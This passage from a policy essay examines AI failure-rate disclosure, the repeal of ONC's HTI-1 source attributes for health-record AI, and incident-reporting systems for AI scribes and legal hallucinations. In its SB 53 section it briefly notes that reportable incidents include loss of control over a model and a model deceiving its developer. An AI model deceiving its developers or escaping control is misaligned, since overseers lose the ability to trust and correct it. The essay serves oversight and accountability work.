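Legislators could remove part of the legal risk without giving developers the broad immunity in the RISE Act. Federal evidence rules already prevent an injured person from using a repair or new warning made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without that rule, companies might delay repairs. A similar rule could prevent plaintiffs from using a published failure rate to prove what the company knew. They could still sue over the failure itself and use any result the company had kept private.

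This would make publishing safer than secrecy and leave injured people with most of their rights, though it would weaken claims that depend on what the company knew, such as those for punitive damages. To stop companies from gaining protection with a vague sentence, the rule could apply only if the company published the failure rate, the version tested and the method. But the rule wouldn't compensate a vendor for lost sales, so the worst vendors would probably stay silent.

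If all three scribe vendors had to report serious errors per 100 notes on the same set of consultations, buyers wouldn't need to guess what a vendor's silence meant or convert error rates per sentence into rates per note. The salad dressing study suggests that a common label can change what people buy even when the sellers with the best products already disclose. But vendors would tune their products to the measured errors and might neglect others, so somebody would have to keep changing the test cases.

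The requirement would also have to cover every competing vendor. According to the California Department of Justice, makers of certified health-record software told federal officials that it was "unacceptable" for other companies with similar AI products to escape the same disclosure rules. They have a point, because a vendor that must publish a 5% error rate can lose sales to one that has a 10% rate and publishes nothing. California responded that the government shouldn't lower its standards to match the least regulated companies. Extending the rule to those companies would meet both concerns.

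A vendor's silence would matter less if outside testers were protected. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Their proposal mainly covered safety research on large developers' models. For professional products, legislators could also invalidate contract terms that forbid customers to publish tests, while still letting vendors protect patients' data and require accurate descriptions of the method. Researchers would still need money and access to the product, so these protections would help most where a professional body was ready to pay for the work.

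Buyers can act without legislation. A column on VoxEU about the experiment by Jin and colleagues concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A hospital could apply this in its own purchasing rules. If a vendor left its error rate blank, the hospital would assume the worst rate reported by a competitor. Small hospitals could use the same rule through the purchasing groups that already negotiate prices for many of them. The contract should let a hospital share the figures, because otherwise each vendor could disclose them to one customer at a time in confidence.

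The hospital should also ask each vendor to state in writing whether it has tested for a given failure. A vendor that had found a 20% error rate could then hide that it had tested only by lying in a document that a court might later read.

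## Do the intended readers use the documents?

An honest failure profile prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. The best evidence on whether people do probably comes from American health software, where a federal rule has required companies to supply similar documents since January 2025. The government has repealed that requirement, effective 28 December 2026, partly because it found no sign that anybody was reading the documents.

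### What companies had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. As the California Department of Justice points out, nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use it. ONC could therefore reach most American hospitals by setting rules for health record companies such as Epic and Oracle.

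ONC's HTI-1 rule, which it completed in late 2023, covered "predictive decision support interventions". These are tools that support decisions by using patterns learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each such tool in its certified software, a record company had to manage the risks and provide 31 facts, called source attributes, in nine groups:

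| Group | Attributes | What the company had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data represent, and whether the tool uses facts such as race or age |
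| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in tests; any studies of effects on patients |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the company monitors the tool, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the company updates the tool and corrects problems |

A study from before the rule shows why a hospital might want the fields on external validation and performance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic had reported considerably better performance, so a hospital that knew only Epic's figures would have expected too much from the alerts.

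The attributes still fell short of a failure profile. A company had to describe known limitations and overall performance, but not how often each type of error occurred or how staff could catch it. It could also mark some fields, including those on external validation, as unavailable, and so comply with the rule without anyone having tested its tool on outside data. A careful buyer who saw "unavailable" would at least have known what to ask.

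The rule only partly covered general-purpose models. Its definition included any type of model, so it would have applied to a feature that used one to recommend diagnoses within a health record. But the health-record company, not the model's developer, had to describe the model. A company that built such a feature on GPT-4 would have had to describe training data that only OpenAI knew.

The rule also left out most independent vendors. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that companies had to supply attributes for predictive tools included in certified software. Michael Craige, a company founder, overstates the duty in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* when he describes it as covering "every AI-powered tool". An AI scribe from a company that sold no certified software was outside the rule, and most hospitals with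 generative AI get at least some of it from companies other than their records vendor. Scribes supplied by records vendors were a harder case, because it isn't clear that drafting a note supports a decision.

### The government's reasons for repeal

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, the office, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove it. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives several reasons. The first is that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. The office had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of them, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to value the information when choosing tools.

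The claim about clinicians' time came from the health record companies. ASTP/ONC cites a letter that their trade group, the EHR Association, sent on 16 April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. The companies know a good deal about how clinicians use their software and may well be right, but they also had an interest in the answer because they had to produce the attributes and keep them up to date.

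The office's second reason was that the benefits hadn't appeared. When it issued HTI-1, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because it expected hospitals that could compare tools to choose more sensitive ones. By the end of 2025, it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

The third reason was the record companies' complaint that the requirement did not cover some of their competitors. The office acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar tools alike, so a purchasing committee often could not use the attributes to compare a record company's tool with an independent rival's.

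The last reason was the burden on developers, who told the office that the requirements were costly and discouraged innovation. The clearest example in this part of the proposal concerns a different requirement, that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a federal list of standard health data. The list includes types of phone number, which few predictive tools need. The office proposed to shorten that list separately, so the example doesn't support the case against the attributes.

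The proposal also cites President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which required agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. The California Department of Justice replied that an executive order can't by itself justify a repeal, because agencies must still give adequate reasons for changing a rule.

### How the final rule answered the comments

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. It ends the requirements to display the attributes, keep them current and manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

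Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of those who commented on the attributes opposed their removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but answered that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

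A hospital's purchasing committee can use a document before buying a tool, even if no doctor reads the document at the bedside. The FDA is only a partial substitute, because many of the tools in health records fall outside its review of medical devices.

The nondiscrimination rule, which ONC is relying on as a safeguard, is also an awkward substitute for the attributes, because repealing them weakens it. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar facts as inputs, and hospitals could find this information in the attributes. The California Department of Justice had warned that hospitals would find this duty much harder to fulfil without them.

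*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that ONC also argued that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost and that the requirements affected relatively few developers. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that affects few developers also costs less in total, and those few developers supply software to most American hospitals.

ONC treated the privacy and security criteria differently. It had proposed to drop all 13, but kept them after most commenters objected. Health care providers had argued that without federal certification they would have to verify the security features themselves, and small and rural providers worried that they couldn't negotiate for the features in their contracts. Gayed approves of the distinction because buyers can't easily check security, whereas how a company explains its AI is a design choice they can judge.

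That is a fair description of how a screen looks, but not of whether a sepsis alert works. A rural hospital can't check a vendor's validation study, just as it can't check the vendor's encryption, and its bargaining position is equally weak in both cases. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the attributes will have to require them in its purchase agreement, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital systems will probably get them, while small hospitals will depend more on purchasing groups or on whatever the vendor chooses to supply.

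The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule the day it was released, saying that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though the association was still evaluating the details.

### Whether committees were the real readers

Craige makes the fullest case that the attributes were meant for institutions. Purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees need standard information to compare vendors and audit the tools they already have. He argues that without a federal standard, each hospital has to design its own questions for every algorithm.

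The wording of the HTI-1 regulation supports him. Record companies had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the attributes, but they didn't have to show them to every clinician. The rule could therefore have worked as intended even if overall use was low. For example, if five people at a hospital with 2,000 clinicians read the document before the hospital buys a tool, all 2,000 work with a tool that somebody has checked, even though very few of the staff have opened the document.

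A well-known case shows what such readers might catch. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, they tended to cost less than equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. A committee that read "predicted cost" under output and "find the sickest patients" under intended use could have noticed the mismatch, though a nurse looking at one patient's score probably couldn't have.

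The example assumes that the company would describe the output frankly and that a committee member would know why cost is a poor measure of need. It shows that the attributes could have helped a committee, but not whether committees used them.

Health care providers told staff at the California Department of Justice that they needed clear and comprehensive information from software companies, and hospitals in the department's inquiry had said that they knew little about their vendors' models. The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but it began more than two years before the attributes became available, so it doesn't show whether hospitals used them.

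The other evidence is the Coalition for Health AI's member survey of March 2025, in which about 90% of respondents rated transparency as important. Support was particularly high for publishing models' limitations and risks, and for testing models for bias in real use. The respondents came from technology companies, universities and professional services as well as health systems, so an unknown share of them would never read an attribute before buying a tool. People who join a coalition on responsible health AI and answer its survey are also likely to favour transparency more than a typical hospital manager does.

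People can value a document that they never open. Most people would agree that loan terms should be public, but many borrowers don't read them. The survey is still some help in deciding what to put in a document, since members were especially keen on limitations and risks. To measure use, the coalition would have to ask hospitals which tools they had bought in the past year, whether anyone had opened the attributes and what they did as a result. Asking for committee minutes would be safer than relying on memory.

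### How much the missing evidence shows

We can't infer much from ONC's lack of evidence, because use of the attributes mostly isn't publicly recorded. Electronic health record companies may log who opened what, and hospital committees may keep minutes, but neither normally publishes these records. A hospital that rejected a sepsis tool after reading its attributes would have little reason to announce it.

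Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that hospital committees use the attributes or don't. Let *q* be the probability that public evidence would have appeared within a year if they did. If no evidence appears, the probability that committees use the attributes falls to

0.5 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − 0.5*q*)

If *q* is 10%, the result is 47%, barely lower than the initial 50%. If *q* is 80%, the result is 17%. The true value of *q* is unknown, but it was probably much nearer to 10%, because nobody had a duty to report on use during the year.

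The same proposal shows that ONC could get better evidence when record companies reported it. To justify removing a different criterion, on merging other providers' information into a patient's record, ASTP/ONC cites the companies' own testing reports for 2024, which show that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million problems. Figures for all of 2025, the first year of the attributes, could not have been ready when the proposal came out on 29 December.

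ONC could have asked the largest health-record companies how many hospitals had at least one person who had opened an attribute, broken down by the person's role. This would have cost little compared with building the displays. A count near zero after two or three years would be strong evidence for repeal. A high count would show that people opened the attributes, but not that doing so improved anyone's decisions.

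The forecast savings in sepsis care needed even more time. A hospital would have to compare tools, choose a better one, install it and treat patients earlier, and then researchers would have to measure the result. Few hospitals replace a sepsis tool within a year. ONC's forecast of up to $3 billion may have been too optimistic, but the lack of published results by December 2025 doesn't show that.

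ONC estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $108.1 million a year. If the attributes and the related risk management accounted for a third of that, a share chosen only for illustration, repealing them would save about $36 million a year. The high end of the sepsis forecast averages $300 million a year, so the requirement would have paid for itself if it had achieved 12% of that figure. One quiet year can't rule out a benefit of that size, but the calculation doesn't show that there was any benefit.

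ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the attributes during care, but it has offered very little evidence about committees. Its critics have shown that hospitals want such information, but have offered just as little evidence about whether hospitals used it.

### Which formats change decisions

Several research teams have watched people use documents about AI. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to build a model. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, a document like a model card that describes training data. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the other engineers. This is direct evidence that people read such documents when they are available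 and relevant to the task. But the sample was small, the participants knew that someone was observing them, and noticing a problem doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

*Interactive Model Cards*, by Anamaria Crisan and colleagues (2022), compares ordinary model cards with versions that let readers explore a model's behaviour. The team interviewed 30 people, including both experts and analysts who use models without specialist training. The interviews gave designers a good idea of what confuses readers, but they didn't measure whether either format led to better choices.

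In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had sparse cards or none, and found that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. The cards may therefore have influenced which models people chose. But the increase doesn't show that people chose better, because a detailed card can make a model look more trustworthy whether or not it suits the user's purpose, and an effective failure profile would sometimes reduce downloads.

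*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, tested something closer to a failure profile. In the study, 225 people worked with AI on one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some also saw short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's mistakes and by encouraging them to rely on it where it did better than they did. None of the tasks was medical or legal, and a busy doctor might ignore such descriptions. But the experiment did test the kind of warning a doctor or lawyer would need from a failure profile, one specific enough to apply to the case at hand.

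Medicine has stronger evidence on labels, though it concerns drugs rather than software. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a one-page table showing how often patients had good and bad outcomes with and without a drug. In one trial, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some received the usual small-print summary with each advertisement, and others received the box instead. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of those with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others. The share who knew that this drug was much more effective was 70% with the box and 8% with the usual summary.

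The choice was hypothetical, and comparing two drugs is simpler than comparing two AI scribes. But both groups had written information about the drugs, so the difference came from its content and format. Regulators who had seen only the group with the small print might have concluded that patients have no use for drug information. ONC may have made a similar mistake if hospitals ignored the attributes because 31 descriptions, many about process, didn't help them choose. The California Department of Justice similarly urged ONC to revise the documents if providers found them hard to use.

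When readers see information also affects whether they use it. Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and Norman Sadeh (2013) tested a short list of "Privacy Facts" for phone apps, first with 20 people in a laboratory and then with 366 online. At the time, Android showed an app's permissions only after the user selected it for download. The researchers put a clearer list on the page where people compared apps, which helped them choose apps that asked for fewer permissions. Similarly, a hospital committee would have more use for error rates while comparing vendors than after signing a contract.

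The formats that changed decisions were short, specific and available when the decision was being made. For an AI scribe, that suggests giving the purchasing committee a one-page table showing how often each product under consideration makes each serious error. A doctor would need something shorter, such as a reminder beside the note from a telephone appointment to check for an invented physical examination. The full technical record could remain available to auditors. The Regulatory Review article proposes that the attributes be machine-readable and carry version numbers, which would suit auditors and help a hospital notice when an update had made its table out of date.

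None of these studies involved hospital purchasing committees, the readers HTI-1's defenders have in mind. Researchers could test these committees by giving them descriptions of two sepsis tools, one of which had done badly on outside data. They would randomly assign each committee either the 31 attributes or a one-page table of error rates, then count how many in each group chose the better tool. If the formats differed as much as they did in the heartburn trial, about 28 committees in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. To detect a smaller improvement, from 30% to 50% choosing the better tool, they would need about 93 in each group, or 186 in all, which is most of the health systems in the Coalition for Health AI.

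## Can reports of failures in use fill the gap?

Incident reports, which are accounts of failures in real use, are good for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, a clinician who finds a sentence in a transcript that the patient never spoke can report it without having a category for it. Incident reports can also describe what a test leaves out, such as who checked the output and what harm followed.

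Reports of failures don't count the uses in which nothing went wrong. A hospital with five reports about its AI scribe may not know whether they came from 500 consultations or 50,000. Staff also notice only some failures, and report only some of those.

### Why a count of reports isn't a failure rate

Three numbers determine the failure rate, and a database of reports normally holds just the first:

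failure rate = reports ÷ (uses × share of failures that people report)

In this invented example, a database has 50 reports of wrong medicines for each of two scribes. The database wouldn't have the other figures.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 50 |
| Consultations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 consultations | 5 | 50 |
| Share of failures that people report | 1% | 20% |
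| Actual failures | 5,000 | 250 |
| Actual failure rate | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The two scribes have the same number of reports. B has ten times as many reports per consultation, yet A fails twice as often. If a buyer knew only that a scribe had between 100,000 and a million consultations, and that people reported between 1% and 20% of its failures, 50 reports would be compatible with any failure rate from 0.025% to 5%. More reports wouldn't narrow that range much, because most of the uncertainty is in the number of consultations and the share of failures that people report. That share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a news story or a new "report a problem" button.

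Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects, so they often compare the kinds of reports instead. If 30 of A's 50 reports concerned allergies, compared with 5 of B's 50, somebody should check how A handles allergies. This comparison doesn't require knowing the number of consultations, but it can't show which scribe is safer overall.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of AI failures in a profession, a database of court cases involving AI-invented material that he started in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

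Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An invented case appears there only if the person filing it misses the error, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often AI tools invent cases. It is better evidence about checking, since somebody should have caught each error before filing. Entries give the kind of error and the penalty, but some list the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", so a law firm can't use the database to compare products. Most cases also involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

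The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. When Robert wrote, the fourth quarter's count was 117, on pace for about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He has developed a tool that checks citations, so playing down the problem doesn't help him sell the tool.

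He may be right about the models, but the count would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully or judges stopped remarking on invented citations. Counts for recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions. The number of filings with invented citations also doesn't necessarily track how often models invent them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that the rate of invented citations was no longer falling consistently. GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The number of affected court filings kept growing, probably in part because more people were using the tools. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the experiment doesn't test Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

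Lee (2026), a British barrister who keeps a similar list, is more worried. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee recalls knowing of two or three UK cases in February 2025 and expecting better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026 the list had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. People without lawyers account for 64% and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that these figures "do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct among different groups". Neither Lee nor Charlotin knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so their counts can't show whether the problem is large.

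Failure rates are easier to calculate in scholarship, because researchers can check every reference in a paper instead of waiting for a complaint. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Courts could commission a similar audit of filings, which would show the share of citations that are invented but still not the rate for each AI product.

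Reports can also improve tests. *Who Checks the Citations?* sorts the errors in real court filings into types and introduces a benchmark for software that checks citations. A tester who started from those types would be less likely to check only for nonexistent cases and miss misquotations of real ones.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers every field, and anyone can submit a case, even a doubtful one. Its editors work from public sources such as news articles and lawsuits. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editors record "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" without ruling on whether each is true. They group reports about one event into a single record, which lists the developer, the deployer and the people harmed separately. That would help someone work out who could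 have prevented a failure.

The entry rules exclude much of what a professional would want in a failure profile. An incorrect answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. A near miss counts only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm, and the guide's definition of a system can include its human operators and workflow. So if a doctor reviewing a draft note deletes an examination that the AI invented, the editors could reasonably decide that the safeguard worked and leave the case out. But errors that doctors catch are probably much more common than errors that injure patients, and colleagues need to hear about them to know what to look for.

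A nurse whose hospital has kept an error quiet also has no public source to submit, and the database can't offer that nurse confidentiality as a private reporting system can.

### Patient-safety reports

American hospitals have private systems of this kind. Staff report errors internally, and the hospital can pass the reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses reports from many providers. A 2005 federal law makes these reports confidential and mostly unavailable to people suing the hospital, although it doesn't protect the patient's medical record. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI-related safety events confidentially through such channels.

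The organisations can send warnings and advice to their members, but the public sees little of the underlying data. ECRI, a nonprofit that runs one of them, named misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Hospitals can learn from this ranking which subject deserves attention, but not how often any chatbot fails.

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes many of these reports, but they weren't designed to identify errors by AI. When Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices in 2024, they judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell.

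In a 2023 study, David Lyell and colleagues analyzed 266 safety events reported to the FDA for medical devices that use machine learning. Only 7% involved problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device itself. A developer testing its own product could easily miss these problems. Most AI scribes aren't regulated as medical devices, however, so a report of a scribe recording the wrong dose may never reach the FDA. A hospital's internal form may not have a field for AI either, in which case the error is recorded as an ordinary documentation mistake.

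### The aviation model

People who want better AI incident reporting often cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the other airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, a hospital that tells only its own doctors about an AI scribe's invented examinations leaves doctors at other hospitals unwarned.

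The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, funds the reporting system, but NASA runs it because people are more willing to confess to an organisation that can't punish them. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, removes other identifying details and, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, destroys the original after processing. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names included.

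Reporting also gives pilots limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
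- The pilot sent a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

This protects pilots from certain FAA penalties, not from lawsuits.

People who file reports get something useful back. NASA's analysts warn whoever can fix a hazard, and have issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. Pilots can also search a public database and read a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA doesn't verify the reports. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

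Even this system can't produce a failure rate by itself. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and had nearly recovered by 2023. Analysts can adjust for changes in air traffic because governments and airlines count flights. There is no comparable public count of the legal briefs or medical notes people write with each AI product.

| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection | What users get back |
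|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | NASA | Confidentiality; limited immunity from FAA penalties | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and their staff | An outside safety organisation | Confidentiality; limits on use in lawsuits | Advice, mostly to members |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a public source | Independent editors | None for people named in public sources | Public records of incidents |
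| Charlotin's court database | Courts, through their decisions; people who refer cases | An independent researcher | None; courts may already have named and fined the lawyer | Public list with errors and penalties |

Patient safety organisations come closest to the aviation system because they have an outside operator and confidentiality, but they don't waive professional penalties. Of these three features, the two public databases have only an outside operator. That is enough for court cases, which are already public, but it gives a lawyer no reason to admit to a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

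A bar could offer that reason by waiving discipline for a lawyer who inadvertently cited an invented case, corrected the filing and reported the error within 10 days. The court could still impose a fine, and the client could still sue. But the aviation model's confidentiality and immunity can only encourage people to report failures they notice. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually finds out, while a doctor who signs a note containing an invented sentence may never know.

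### One report for every affected company

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts. A standard form would collect the details others need to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Companies would offer good-faith testers the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected and record what developers did about them.

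Central routing matters because products can share the flaws of the models they are built on. Suppose a clinic notices that its scribe adds sentences after silences. Today it would probably tell the vendor, which might adjust its own filter and tell nobody else. Under the proposal, the clinic would submit one report naming the product, version and conditions. The center would identify the underlying speech model, then alert its developer and the other vendors that use it. Those vendors or the center could then warn the hospitals they supply.

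To do this, the center needs to know who uses which model. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose who deploys their models, which would supply part of this information. Nobody has a full list of users for a model like Whisper, which anyone can download, so the center would also have to publish its warnings.

In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that implements part of the proposal. Without it, filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires only six fields, with up to 30 if relevant, and selects the developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive the report. Its design is based on a survey of 12 existing systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues,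 2026, *FLARE-AI*).

FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the tool produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The recipients Zhu and colleagues described didn't include hospitals, law firms or other deployers. The tool can therefore help a clinic reach OpenAI, but it doesn't yet help OpenAI's other customers learn what the clinic found.

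Legal protection for researchers has advanced too, but companies can choose whether to offer it. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that invite outsiders to find security flaws, introduced standard terms in January for protecting good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, and that OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of testers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 AI vendors with no channel for security reports and seven that refused reports about AI.

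These protections are mainly for researchers who deliberately test a system. A nurse who notices a wrong dose during ordinary work is more likely to worry about the employer, the patient's privacy or being blamed for the error. Patient safety organisations address those worries better than a promise from OpenAI not to sue.

### What the law requires

Legislators have also required some companies to report incidents, but mostly very serious ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition normally doesn't cover an invented precedent that loses a client's case or a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches.

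Two groups of companies have to report these incidents:

| Who must report | To whom | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | National authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died because of the system | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |

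The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that postponed the main high-risk rules. Once those rules apply, a bank that discovers a serious incident with its credit-scoring system will have to tell the provider first and then the authorities. This gets useful information from the deployer to the developer, but not to other banks that use the same system. Many ordinary tools also fall outside the high-risk category. For example, a legal research tool can be high-risk when judges use it but generally isn't when a law firm does.

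California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through routes such as help with weapons or a cyberattack without human oversight. An AI scribe's error that put the wrong dose in 60 patients' notes would probably not qualify, even if all 60 were harmed.

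Members of the public can report critical incidents to the same office, which must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. Both laws are about catastrophes, and their thresholds make sense for that purpose, but doctors and lawyers won't learn much from these reports about the errors they meet at work.

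### Usage logs and who should run the system

A developer could argue that its own logs would serve better than voluntary reports. The logs record how often people used each version of a model, which incident databases do not. They may also show a sudden rise in complaints within hours of an update, whereas a hospital might take months to notice the same change.

But the logs rarely show whether an answer was right, and they don't cover downloaded copies of models or some business use. Automated monitors can flag suspicious answers, but they also make errors. A developer that found a bad result would also have the usual reasons to keep it private.

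The vendor's logs are more useful for finished products because they can include the number of notes and how much doctors edited them. A reporting system could ask each vendor for the number of uses each month, by version and type of task, without patient data. Outside researchers could provide a rougher denominator for courts. Stanford HAI lists a November 2026 project by Javokhir Arifov and colleagues, who used documented hallucination cases to calibrate AI detectors and track the growth of AI-written material in four state courts.

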